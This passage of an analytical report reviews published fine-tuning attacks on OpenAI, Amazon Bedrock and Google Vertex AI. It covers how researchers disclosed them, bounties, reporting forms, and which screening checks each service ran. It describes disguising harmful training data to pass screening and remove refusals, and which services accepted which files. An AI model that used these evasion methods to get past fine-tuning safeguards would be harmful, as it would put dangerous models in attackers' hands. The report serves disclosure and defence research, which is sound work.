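| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | During joint red-teaming | New safeguards, including a filter on some prompts |
| Pelrine and colleagues, 2023 | None mentioned | | |
| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | During red-teaming, with over 90 days' notice | No change attributed to the notice |
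| Kazdan and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | First report on 17 January 2025, formal bug report on 23 January | Acknowledgement and bounty on 21 February |
| Kazdan and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic | Before publication, no date given | Acknowledgement |
| Davies and colleagues, 2025 | None mentioned | | |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | "Some affected companies" | Before publication | None reported |

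Everything in the last column comes from the researchers' own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the wording that Kazdan and colleagues published about them, so those two entries are the best supported.

### OpenAI's responses in 2023 and 2024

Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication and were still in discussions with the company when they published. They expected these talks to lead to new safeguards and warned readers that the experiments might then be impossible to repeat, which they considered acceptable if models became safer. Two months later, OpenAI still accepted openly harmful files for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

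Zhan and colleagues were the only team in 2023 to report a specific change by a provider. OpenAI had begun filtering some prompts, which made their attack harder but did not stop their training examples. By December, OpenAI was blocking those examples.

Halawi and colleagues worked closely with OpenAI throughout their research. When they published, they reassured readers that nobody could then launch the attack, because OpenAI let only trusted commercial partners fine-tune GPT-4. They did not claim that notifying OpenAI had led to this restriction, and it probably hadn't, because most customers were already unable to fine-tune GPT-4 when Zhan and colleagues tested it the year before.

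The restriction gave OpenAI time to find a better defence. Halawi and colleagues suggested a similar limit, with monitoring of the trusted partners, as a compromise for any model far more capable than its open-weight competitors. But OpenAI later offered fine-tuning of newer models more widely, and its screening still missed this kind of disguise when Egler and colleagues tried it in 2025.

### A $2,000 bounty

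In January 2025, Kazdan and colleagues reported their attack through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and awarded the bounty five weeks after the first report. The bounty was $2,000, according to the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. That was far more than the roughly $85 they had spent fine-tuning GPT-4o for the attack, but it probably didn't cover much of their time.

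OpenAI endorsed a statement that its fine-tuning team "confirmed their understanding of the vulnerability and gave us permission to publish this". Anthropic endorsed a similar one. Neither statement mentions a fix, and the researchers don't report one. Egler and colleagues later included a new version of these researchers' data in their experiments with GPT-4.1, and OpenAI accepted the data.

The word "permission" is unusual, because software security researchers can normally publish without a company's agreement once they have given it enough time. Kazdan and colleagues do not say whether they needed OpenAI's consent or asked as a courtesy, or what they would have done if the company had refused. The relationship was at least friendly. In *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*, a post on the website of the software company ServiceNow, Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri thank OpenAI's security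 team for supporting the disclosure.

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku through Amazon's cloud service and told Anthropic, the model's developer, but they do not mention telling Amazon. Anthropic could try to make future models better at keeping their refusals, but Amazon ran the service that had accepted the training data. Anthropic may have passed the report on, and Amazon may have acted on it, but neither step is on record.

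### Studies that mention no notice, or very little

Murphy and colleagues attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using Amazon's service for Claude. They write that they "coordinated with some affected companies" before publication to give those companies time to add safeguards, but they do not name the companies or describe any response. The word "some" suggests that they did not contact at least one of the four companies. The omission would matter most if that company was Google, because its Vertex AI service did not screen training data at all.

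Pelrine and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits to use its models, which shows that the company supported the research but not that it saw the results in advance. When they published, they wrote that GPT-4 fine-tuning was still vulnerable to all their attacks. Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also do not mention notifying OpenAI, but a government institute may well have contacts at AI companies that it would not describe in a paper.

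It is also unclear whether OpenAI had advance notice of Bowen and colleagues' 2024 attack on GPT-4o. Murphy and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 study, later summarised it without mentioning any notice to OpenAI.

If a paper doesn't mention notifying the provider, that is weak evidence that the team didn't, because the field has no standard place to report notification and a team could easily leave it out. Qi and colleagues reported it in a statement on ethics and reproducibility, Halawi and colleagues in an impact statement, and Murphy and colleagues in an appendix. Only Kazdan and colleagues gave it a section of its own.

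A company can also respond independently of a formal notice. OpenAI's most detailed public response to any of these experiments was its own research into Betley and colleagues' results with insecure code.

### How software security does it

Three conventions of software security would have made this record much more informative: deadlines, public identifiers and confirmation that a fix works.

A deadline sets how long the company has before the researcher publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Halawi and colleagues gave OpenAI slightly more than that and said this followed the conventions of responsible disclosure. None of the other teams report setting a deadline. Without one, a company has less reason to hurry, and readers cannot tell how long it had to respond.

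A public identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw. In software, this is usually a CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Pelrine and colleagues cite three CVE entries for flaws in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on top of language models. One of them, CVE-2023-36189, describes a flaw in versions before 0.0.247, so anyone using the toolkit can check whether they need to update.

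Pelrine and colleagues' attacks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service have no such catalogue entry. A catalogue number alone would not help much, because a hosted service has no public version number for its screening. An entry for a fine-tuning flaw would need to list at least the provider, the model, the account type and the dates of testing.

Confirming a fix is harder still, because a provider could block the reported file but accept a slightly different one that does the same damage. In ordinary software, the company can often correct the faulty lines of code, and the researcher can check that the original attack no longer works. Checking a fine-tuning fix requires retesting the original file and also trying new ones built on the same principle. Egler and colleagues tried such new files, but to test a detector rather than to check OpenAI's fixes.

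These retests depend on shared data, and the teams disagreed about how much to share. Pelrine and colleagues published their datasets. Murphy and colleagues released a toolkit with harmful datasets so that companies could test their own services. They argued that their attacks were simple enough for a determined attacker to discover anyway. Halawi and colleagues also favoured openness, arguing that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it.

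Qi and colleagues planned to release their code but withheld the forbidden requests and the models' answers, some of which contained what might have been real links to malicious websites. They also published results on a public set of less practical requests so that others could check the findings. Davies and colleagues withheld their questions about explosives, planned to release the ones about copyright, and invited researchers who wanted to repeat the work to contact them. For the most dangerous material, sharing data on request seems the better compromise, because it lets a provider or another research team repeat the test without giving the data to everyone.

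### Where to send a report

A researcher who wants to report a flaw also has to find out where to send the report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. They found that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels or which ones applied to a particular flaw.

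| Reporting system | Accepts | Fields to fill in | Anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content report | Safety incidents | 12 to 15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 9 to 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 10 to 12 | No | Yes |

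Each of these systems accepts reports only about the company's own products. The comparison covered the most prominently discussed systems and did not include Amazon or Microsoft, so it does not show what channels those two companies have.

It can be unclear whether a fine-tuning attack counts as a security vulnerability or a content problem, since it exploits a weakness in the service and results in forbidden content. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI treated Kazdan and colleagues' attack as a security bug and paid for the report. This is a useful precedent for later researchers, but one payment does not establish what OpenAI's programme will cover in future.

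Cases where harmless data weakens a model's refusals are even harder to classify, because there is no attacker and a customer may notice the problem before it has harmed anyone. Longpre and colleagues prefer the broader term "flaw", which covers any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intends harm. By that definition, Qi and colleagues' results with ordinary datasets are as reportable as their attacks.

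Most existing forms also have a field only for the model's name, but developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it. For fine-tuning, the missing details could misdirect an investigation. If someone reported only that "Claude Haiku" had lost its refusals, Anthropic would not know that the training had taken place on Amazon's service.

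Flaws that let a model produce sexual material involving children are almost impossible for outsiders to document, because in many places even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Zhan and colleagues wrote test requests for every prohibited use in OpenAI's policy except this one, which they left out because including it would have broken the law. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on reporting such flaws. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models for sexual content involving minors, but independent researchers can't check that test in the way they check the others.

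### One report for several companies

Longpre and colleagues' proposed solution, also called FLARE-AI, is an open-source form for reporting flaws. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. A researcher must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The form produces a structured file, which the researcher can download or send to the developers, security agencies and databases they choose. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

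The form's design draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amazon and Microsoft were again absent. Some of the organisations that helped design the form have committed to connecting their own systems to it.

A form like this could have helped in at least two of the cases above. Kazdan and colleagues could have used it to send one report to both Anthropic and Amazon. Murphy and colleagues could have used it to tell every affected company with little extra work, and their readers would know which companies had been told. Sharing reports matters because the same disguised data may work on several services, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

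But FLARE-AI mainly addresses how reports are sent, and the record of fine-tuning attacks is weakest on what happened afterwards. The form doesn't require a company to reply by a deadline, describe what it changed or let the researcher test the fix. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses. They also list flaws that spread through fine-tuning and other parts of the AI supply chain as an area for future development.

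Longpre and colleagues say flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software. They also call for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Without it, researchers who tell a company about an attack may be admitting that they broke its terms of use.

### Credits, early access and independence

OpenAI gave several of these teams credits or access. Qi and colleagues received a grant of research credits, and Pelrine and colleagues also received credits. Zhan and colleagues tested GPT-4 fine-tuning through a collaboration with OpenAI. Halawi and colleagues received both early access and credits.

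How much this help mattered depends on the experiment. Qi and colleagues could easily have paid for their smallest attack without a grant, although testing many models and having GPT-4 judge the answers would have cost more. Halawi and colleagues needed far more training data, about 21 million tokens for the first stage alone. At the $0.24 per thousand tokens that Zhan and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, one run of that stage would have cost

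$$\frac{21{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\times \$0.24 \approx \$5{,}000$$

That is about 80 times the $63 that Zhan and colleagues estimated for training their own model. But access was more important than money for both teams, because an ordinary customer could not fine-tune GPT-4 at any price.

Early access benefits safety because researchers can find a flaw while few people can exploit it, and a company can more easily delay or restrict a product it has not yet released widely. It may also put researchers in direct contact with the people who can fix the problem. Zhan and colleagues received OpenAI's response in time to test it and include the result in their paper.

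The drawback is that the company decides who may test its product. It can choose researchers it trusts, set conditions and stop cooperating with those whose work it dislikes. The published papers show no signs of this, and two that OpenAI made possible reached conclusions unfavourable to the company. Zhan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's new safeguards had not blocked their data, and Halawi and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning access might allow "arbitrary compromise" of a model's safety behaviour.

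This is only limited reassurance, because the studies most affected by company pressure would be the ones that were never published. A team that hopes for access to the next model might choose a less critical question or drop an awkward result, and readers wouldn't know. The papers also don't describe the conditions of access, such as whether OpenAI could review a draft or delay publication.

Restricted access also makes results harder to verify. Researchers needed OpenAI's approval to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment while the company limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted partners.

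Other ties are less direct. Dvijotham, one of the researchers behind the attack that earned the bounty, worked at ServiceNow, which uses OpenAI's models in its products through Microsoft's cloud. Dvijotham and colleagues told ServiceNow's customers that those products use the standard models, not fine-tuned ones. Qi and colleagues had a co-author at IBM, and one of their groups received support from a joint programme between Amazon and Virginia Tech. A member of Meta's generative AI team commented on their draft, which included attacks on Meta's Llama-2. Such ties are common in AI research and need not bias a result, but they make it hard to find a team with no links to the industry it tests.

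A bounty ties researchers to the company less than credits or early access do, because the company pays after they have their result. It can still influence them if payment depends on keeping quiet until the company agrees to publication. Kazdan and colleagues got agreement to publish, but they don't specify the terms of the bounty programme.

Murphy and colleagues paid for their work with FAR AI's unrestricted funds. Fine-tuning jobs on the commercial services cost about $50 each, so a nonprofit could afford a broad study without a company's help, as long as the services were open to ordinary customers.

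## What did the studies of more than one provider find?

Most of the attack studies tested one company's service, usually OpenAI's, but two teams tested more than one. Murphy and colleagues attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Kazdan and colleagues attacked one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both teams obtained harmful models from every service they tried. Their figures are more useful as a record of which checks each service ran than as a ranking of providers, which neither study was designed to produce.

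### Nine models on three services

FAR AI published interim results from the broader study in February 2025, in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), and the full paper in July. The team chose the strongest models that each company let customers fine-tune. The July paper covers five OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), three Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models.

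To measure harm, the researchers used StrongREJECT, a public test with 60 forbidden requests in six categories. GPT-4o mini judged whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and how convincing its answer was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\times\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}$$

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c is the rating for convincingness. A model's score is the average over all its answers. It is not a harmfulness rate, because a model that answered every request and got 4 out of 5 on both scales would score 0.75, the same as one that refused a quarter of the requests and got 5 out of 5 on both scales for the rest.

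Before fine-tuning, the models in the February tests refused almost everything, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score, at 6%. After fine-tuning, all of them scored over 80% and rarely refused. In July, the team compared ten combinations of training data and test wording. The most damaging kind of data brought models from all three companies close to the maximum score. Rewording the requests without fine-tuning generally had a limited effect, so most of the increase came from the training. For GPT-4.1, the process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a researcher's time.

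A high score does not guarantee useful answers, because the judge cannot assess whether instructions are correct or complete. In February, the team also attacked an open-weight model, a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1, and one attempt scored over 93%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They reported a lower-scoring version that still gave detailed answers.

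The team also tested the general ability of OpenAI's models with 570 MMLU exam questions. GPT-4.1 mini got worse after fine-tuning, but the other three stayed about as capable as before when fine-tuned on the most damaging kinds of data. The paper gives no such results for Gemini or Claude, so it is less certain that those models would keep their full ability after an attack.

### What each service let through

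| | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the models tested | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Screened training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained on entirely harmful files | No, the team had to disguise the data | No, the team had to disguise the data | Yes |
| Ordinary dataset that the team first tried | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Experiments cut short because of cost | GPT-4 | None reported | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

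Amazon's screening rejected the ordinary dataset and also blocked the Claude jobs that used the plainest form of the harmful data, even when the files were disguised. But Amazon still trained Claude on other versions of the data, which did at least as much damage as the plainest form when tested on the other models.

Murphy and colleagues also wrote in February that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the closed models, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend them. The claim about filters is convincing, because a filter can check the same harmful answer that a customer would receive. The criticism of developers is overstated, since two of the three services screened training data, and the moderation notice that Kazdan and colleagues saw suggests that OpenAI also filtered some answers.

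It is harder to tell whether any of the services tested the models before releasing them. In the team's experiments with GPT-4, a model trained on the more damaging data behaved much as before when the researchers made their requests plainly, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the damage. The plainest form of the data raised GPT-4o's score on ordinary requests from almost nothing to around 0.35, and OpenAI released that model too. This case is more informative because a test that used similar requests should have registered the change. Perhaps OpenAI tolerated that much harm, tested for different kinds of content, or was not yet testing these models.

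The results for Google apply only to Vertex AI, and Murphy and colleagues do not describe how the Gemini API's safety behaviour differed. Kazdan and colleagues wrote that Google accepted only 4 MB of training data at a time in January 2025. That limit probably belonged to the Gemini API, since a later Google Cloud guide allows files of up to 1 GB on Vertex AI. Nobody can now compare the two services' safeguards, because the Gemini API has had no model that customers can fine-tune since May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

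### How much screening helps when attackers can evade it

Because Vertex AI did not screen training data, the team could train Gemini on entirely harmful data as well as the disguised data it had to use elsewhere, and compare the results. The entirely harmful data produced a score around 50 percentage points higher for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 10 to 20 points higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Screening that only forced attackers to disguise their data would therefore have made an attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash far less harmful. It would have helped much less with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which learned the harmful behaviour so readily that even disguised data brought it near the maximum score. Murphy and colleagues conclude that providers may need to screen more strictly for more susceptible models.

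This comparison is some of the best evidence on how much imperfect screening helps. Studies of a service that screens its data can show that a disguise worked, but not how much more harm the attacker could have done if no disguise had been needed. But the comparison covers only two models from one developer, and the difference varied with the version of the attack.

It also supports the team's observation that newer models sometimes seemed more vulnerable. Both Gemini models ran on the same service, which applied no screening to either, so differences in screening can't explain why one was easier to corrupt. OpenAI's screening, however, had differed between models since at least December 2023.

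### GPT-4o and Claude Haiku with similar data

Kazdan and colleagues tested fewer models, but under more similar conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon, each on 1,000 disguised examples in a single pass. They gave both models the same 300 forbidden requests and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

| Model | Service | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase |
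|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 8.6% | 57% | 48 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon Bedrock | 1.3% | 72% | 71 points |

Claude refused more often than GPT-4o before the attack but less often after it. How often a model refuses before fine-tuning is evidently a poor guide to how well its refusals survive fine-tuning.

The gap of 15 points between the fine-tuned models is too large to come from the choice of test requests alone. If p₁ and p₂ are the two harmfulness rates and n is the number of requests, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

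$$(p_2-p_1)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For rates of 0.57 and 0.72 and 300 requests, the formula gives a difference of about 7 to 23 points. But it leaves out differences between training runs, which reached 26 points in Cao and colleagues' open-weight models. One training run was reported for each company's model, so the gap could shrink considerably if someone repeated the experiment.

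The training files were probably not identical either, because the method called for the model under attack to generate part of the data. The team reported control experiments only for GPT-4o, so their study alone does not show whether Amazon would have blocked an openly harmful file as OpenAI did.

### Why the figures do not rank the providers

A ranking of providers by safeguards would have to include the attacks that failed. The harm to expect from one attempt is roughly

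$$P(\text{release})\times \mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{release}]$$

Expected harm is the chance that the service accepts the file and releases the finished model, multiplied by the average score of the models it releases. Suppose one service accepts every harmful file, another accepts one in ten, and the resulting models all score 0.9. The expected harm is then 0.9 for the first service and 0.09 for the second, but a table of scores for successful attacks would show no difference between them.

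Both studies mainly measured the second factor. The researchers adapted their data until the services accepted it, as a determined attacker would. For an attacker who can keep trying, the chance of eventual success matters more than the chance on one attempt, and strict screening mostly adds cost, delay and a risk of losing the account. Neither study reports how many attempts it took to get data past each service's screening, which would have helped show how much of an obstacle the screening was.

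The models were also very different. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024, and GPT-4.1 was an OpenAI flagship from more than a year later. Each was the strongest model from its developer that the researchers could fine-tune, so they were reasonable choices for testing what an attacker could get. But a difference in their scores could be due to the models' size, age or original safety training as easily as to the providers' checks.

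The training data also differed between providers, which makes their results harder to compare. In the February tests, Murphy and colleagues trained Gemini on 5,000 harmful examples, but GPT-4o and Claude on only 100 each. The July study used more similar data, though Claude still needed a different set of harmless examples because of Amazon's screening. The team tested the effect of switching between the two harmless sets on four OpenAI and Google models. GPT-4o mini generally became more harmful with one set and the remaining three models with the other, and the size of the difference varied greatly. It is therefore unknown whether the substitution raised or lowered Claude's score.

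Some Claude fine-tuning jobs were blocked and some experiments were cut short because of their cost, so averages over all the attacks would cover different attacks for different models.

Another drawback of the scores for the most damaging data is that almost all of them are near the maximum. The plainest data produced more varied scores, and Murphy and colleagues write that they do not know why the more damaging data produced such similar ones. Part of the reason may be that the test leaves no room for higher scores. Two models near the top could still differ greatly in how well they would help with a serious crime.

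### One model, two companies

It is also unclear whether a ranking of providers should attribute Claude's results to Anthropic or Amazon. Anthropic trained the model to refuse, but Amazon carried out the fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

In the ICLR version of their paper, Kazdan and colleagues name Anthropic among the companies that offer fine-tuning of their models and filter the training data. That description omits Amazon's role in fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon may have used filters or rules that Anthropic supplied, but the published results do not show how the two companies divided the work.

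The 72% rate therefore reflects at least two things: Amazon accepted the data, and fine-tuning removed refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Another host might have rejected the file, and another model on Bedrock might have kept more of its refusals. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune the same closed model on two services. Microsoft and OpenAI both sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o, so this test was possible, but neither team tested Microsoft's service.

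### Comparisons that the designs do support

The most reliable comparison is between the same model before and after fine-tuning. The increases in both studies are too large for the random seed or the judge to plausibly explain. They show that OpenAI, Amazon and Google each had a gap in their safeguards in early to mid-2025, for the models and services tested.

The July study also lets readers compare kinds of training data on the same model. At 95% confidence, the kind that did the most damage overall was the most effective against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It was among the top two against Claude 3 Haiku and the top three against Gemini 1.5 Flash. A provider could use such results to decide which attacks to defend against first.

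Two services can be compared where the team submitted the same material to both, as with the ordinary dataset that OpenAI accepted and Amazon rejected. Vertex AI also differs from the other two services in having no data screening. These differences concern particular checks and don't depend on how the fine-tuned models scored.

### Changes since the tests

Because Google still offers fine-tuning, its lack of data screening is the most important of these findings to follow up. The Google Cloud guide to fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models lists size limits, known issues and ways to evaluate a finished model, but no data screening or compulsory safety test. The newer instructions in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, which use Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example, describe an optional evaluation that the customer sets up. The sample code measures how fluent the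 answers are.

Google may run checks that it does not describe there, although Microsoft and OpenAI tell customers about theirs. The latest public direct evidence about screening on Vertex AI is still the July 2025 study, which tested older models.

Amazon and Anthropic do not appear to have announced any change to the checks on Claude. A retest is no longer possible because Amazon has withdrawn Claude 3 Haiku. The ICLR version of Kazdan and colleagues' paper appeared in 2026 but repeats the 57% and 72% figures from the earlier version, so it is not evidence of how the services performed in 2026.

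No newer study of several providers seems to have appeared. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) covers four OpenAI models and four open-weight models, so OpenAI's is the only commercial service it targets. The researchers tested every model that, as of April 2026, OpenAI listed as supporting direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI consistently blocked one type of job on GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for violating its usage policies.

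That study used the same 300 requests and judge instructions as Kazdan and colleagues, but a newer model as the judge. Shared tests like these would make it easier to compare results over time and, if researchers ran them on more than one service, between providers.

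## Why do so few studies compare providers?

All nine main attack studies published from 2023 to 2025 tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and seven tested no other commercial service. The other two also tested Amazon Bedrock, and one of those tested Google's Vertex AI as well. None tested Microsoft's service. The most recent of the nine, *Attack via Overfitting* by Xie, Song and Luo (2025), covers five OpenAI models and five open-weight ones.

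The table shows what each team tested and what it wrote about the choice. *Illusory Safety* and the full paper that followed it count as one study.

| Study | Commercial services | Open-weight models attacked | What the researchers wrote about their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo represented the state of the art in closed models |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | None | Listed the focus on GPT models as a limitation |
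| Pelrine and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | None | GPT-4 was the only public frontier model with the features they studied |
| Halawi and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI | None | Worked through OpenAI's red-teaming programme |
| *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024 | OpenAI | 24 models | GPT models were among the most capable, with state-of-the-art moderation |
| Kazdan and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, Amazon | Llama, Gemma and Mistral models | Cost and data limits restricted the tests |
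| Davies and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | None | No reason given |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Llama and Qwen models | Chose the most powerful models that customers could fine-tune |
| Xie and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI | Five models | Wanted variety in size, architecture and openness |

Looser criteria would increase OpenAI's share of the count. Li and colleagues report results for OpenAI's models, and Egler and colleagues re-created earlier attacks through OpenAI's service.

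All five studies from 2023 and 2024 tested only OpenAI, while two of the four from 2025 tested more than one company. Nine studies are too few to establish a trend, but the timing is a reason to look first at which services researchers could have tested.

### Few services to choose from

Only Pelrine and colleagues give availability as their reason for not comparing providers. In December 2023, they wrote that GPT-4 was the only publicly available frontier model that combined fine-tuning with two other features they attacked, document retrieval and the ability to call outside software. They expected many of their attacks to work on future models with similar features and called this an important question for future work.

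For most of the next year, researchers had few frontier fine-tuning services to compare. Amazon announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in July 2024, after Halawi and colleagues had released their results. Anthropic announced general availability in September, in a notice that Egler and colleagues cite.

By November 2024, a university group had shown that a comparison was possible. For *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Gemini models on the same questions to test how well the services could teach models new facts. They described this as the first evaluation of several companies' fine-tuning services on one dataset. They did not test safety, but they used the two services that a safety comparison would have needed.

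Availability therefore explains why many early studies did not compare providers, but it doesn't explain the 2025 studies. In a February 2025 paper, Davies and colleagues cited Google's and Amazon's fine-tuning services and Microsoft's description of its safety checks, but ran their experiments on OpenAI's service. Xie and colleagues chose ten models for their variety, but used only one commercial service.

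Microsoft's absence is the hardest to explain by a lack of availability, because its customers were fine-tuning GPT-4o by October 2024, when Cohen posted a rejection message from the service. Researchers may have seen Microsoft as a second outlet for models that others had already attacked, although none of them say so. Having the same model on two services would have been an advantage for an audit.

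The age of the available models probably also discouraged some teams. Anthropic's stronger models were not open to this kind of test, and a team that wants to show what an attacker could do with the best available model has little reason to test one as small and old as Claude 3 Haiku. This is also an inference, but it fits the researchers' emphasis on the "most powerful" or "most capable" models in their own explanations.

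### What a comparison would cost

Two teams mention cost as a constraint, but neither gives it as a reason for leaving out a company. Kazdan and colleagues say cost kept them from testing other groups' attacks on commercial models, and Murphy and colleagues say it is why they ran only some of their experiments on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per job on average for closed models. Kazdan and colleagues paid about $85 to train on 3.3 million tokens, at OpenAI's price of $25 per million. Suppose a team wanted to compare four providers using three kinds of data (openly harmful, disguised and harmless), with five different files of each kind. The training fees would be

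$$4\times 3\times 5=60\ \text{jobs},\qquad 60\times\$50=\$3{,}000,\qquad 60\times\$85=\$5{,}100$$

The jobs would take 90 to 240 hours in total at the speeds Murphy and colleagues report, but they can run unattended. The bill could be lower, because a provider might charge nothing for a file it rejects before training, as Microsoft does.

One existing study was larger than this. Murphy and colleagues planned to test up to 16 versions of the harmful data on each of seven closed models. Running every version as a separate job on each model would take 112 jobs and cost about $5,600. They also ran partial tests on two more models.

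The choice of attack can affect the cost more than the number of providers does. The initial training stage in Halawi and colleagues' study used 21 million tokens, which would cost $525 at the price Kazdan and colleagues paid. Using that method for the 20 jobs with disguised data would cost $10,500. If all four companies charged similar prices, the other 40 jobs, at $50 to $85 each, would bring the total to between $12,500 and $13,900. That is a lot for a student project but modest for a funded research group.

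Five files of each kind would be enough to detect only large differences in screening. Suppose one service accepts all five files and another accepts k of them, where k is less than five. If both services were equally strict, and given the total number of acceptances, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

$$\frac{2\binom{5}{k}}{\binom{10}{5+k}}$$

If a study submits five files to each of two services and one service accepts all five, the result depends on how many the other accepts. A two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.8% if the other service accepts none, but 17% if it accepts two. The comparison could therefore distinguish a service that reliably blocks a kind of data from one that lets it through, but detecting smaller differences would require more files and more money.

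Staff time is harder to estimate because no team reports its total hours. Attacking GPT-4.1 took a researcher ten minutes, but only after Murphy and colleagues had worked out the method. At a new service, a team has to learn the file format and size limits, interpret different error messages and often revise its data. At an assumed $50 an hour, 60 hours of this work would cost as much as the cheapest version of the whole training plan. Using models to judge the answers and people to check those judgments would add to the cost.

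A team can split the same number of training jobs between two services without raising its bill much. Training fees therefore can't explain why seven of the nine teams used only one company, though they can explain why a team tested one attack instead of five.

### Services that work differently

A fair comparison is also difficult because the services offer different products. Wu and colleagues point out that Google let customers choose the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that training adjusts. OpenAI did not reveal whether it used this kind of training. The researchers kept the default learning rates and used the same batch size and range of passes through the data for both companies.

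After 30 passes, the OpenAI models could reproduce their training answers almost perfectly, but they did much worse when the questions changed. The Gemini models struggled even to memorise the training data.

A similar difference could easily mislead a safety researcher. If a Gemini model still refused forbidden requests after an attack, the researcher might credit Google's safeguards when in fact the training had little effect. Murphy and colleagues later used the same service to produce very harmful Gemini models, including a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model's difficulty in learning facts evidently did not protect its refusals. Researchers could make this mistake less likely by including a harmless task in each training file and checking that the model had learned it.

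None of the attack studies give these differences as a reason for testing only one provider. The differences complicate comparisons of finished models more than comparisons of screening, because a service's decision to reject a file does not depend on how it would have trained the model.

### Access, accounts and contracts

Four of the seven teams that tested only OpenAI had received credits or early access from the company. Early access largely determined what Halawi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues studied, since most customers could not yet fine-tune GPT-4. We can only infer that OpenAI's support influenced the other two teams. The inference is plausible because credits make another experiment at the same company free, while an experiment elsewhere costs money.

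Losing an account is another possible deterrent, although Kazdan and colleagues mention it only as a limit on attackers, not to explain their choice of providers. Testing more companies gives a team more accounts to lose. If each of k companies independently suspended the team with probability p, the chance of losing at least one account would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each company independently had a 10% chance of suspending the researchers' account, the risk of at least one suspension would rise from 10% for a study of one company to 34% for a study of four. The 10% is an invented figure, as nobody has published the real rate. The consequences of a suspension may also differ between companies, because a university might use its Google, Amazon or Microsoft account for email, storage or unrelated research.

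A team comparing providers also has to consider each company's terms of use, since permission from OpenAI to run an attack would not cover the same attack on Google's service. Longpre and colleagues have called for legal protection for researchers partly because such tests may break a company's rules. These concerns may have discouraged some comparisons, but there is no direct evidence of this. They also apply to studies of one provider, and they didn't stop the two teams that tested several.

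### What the researchers set out to show

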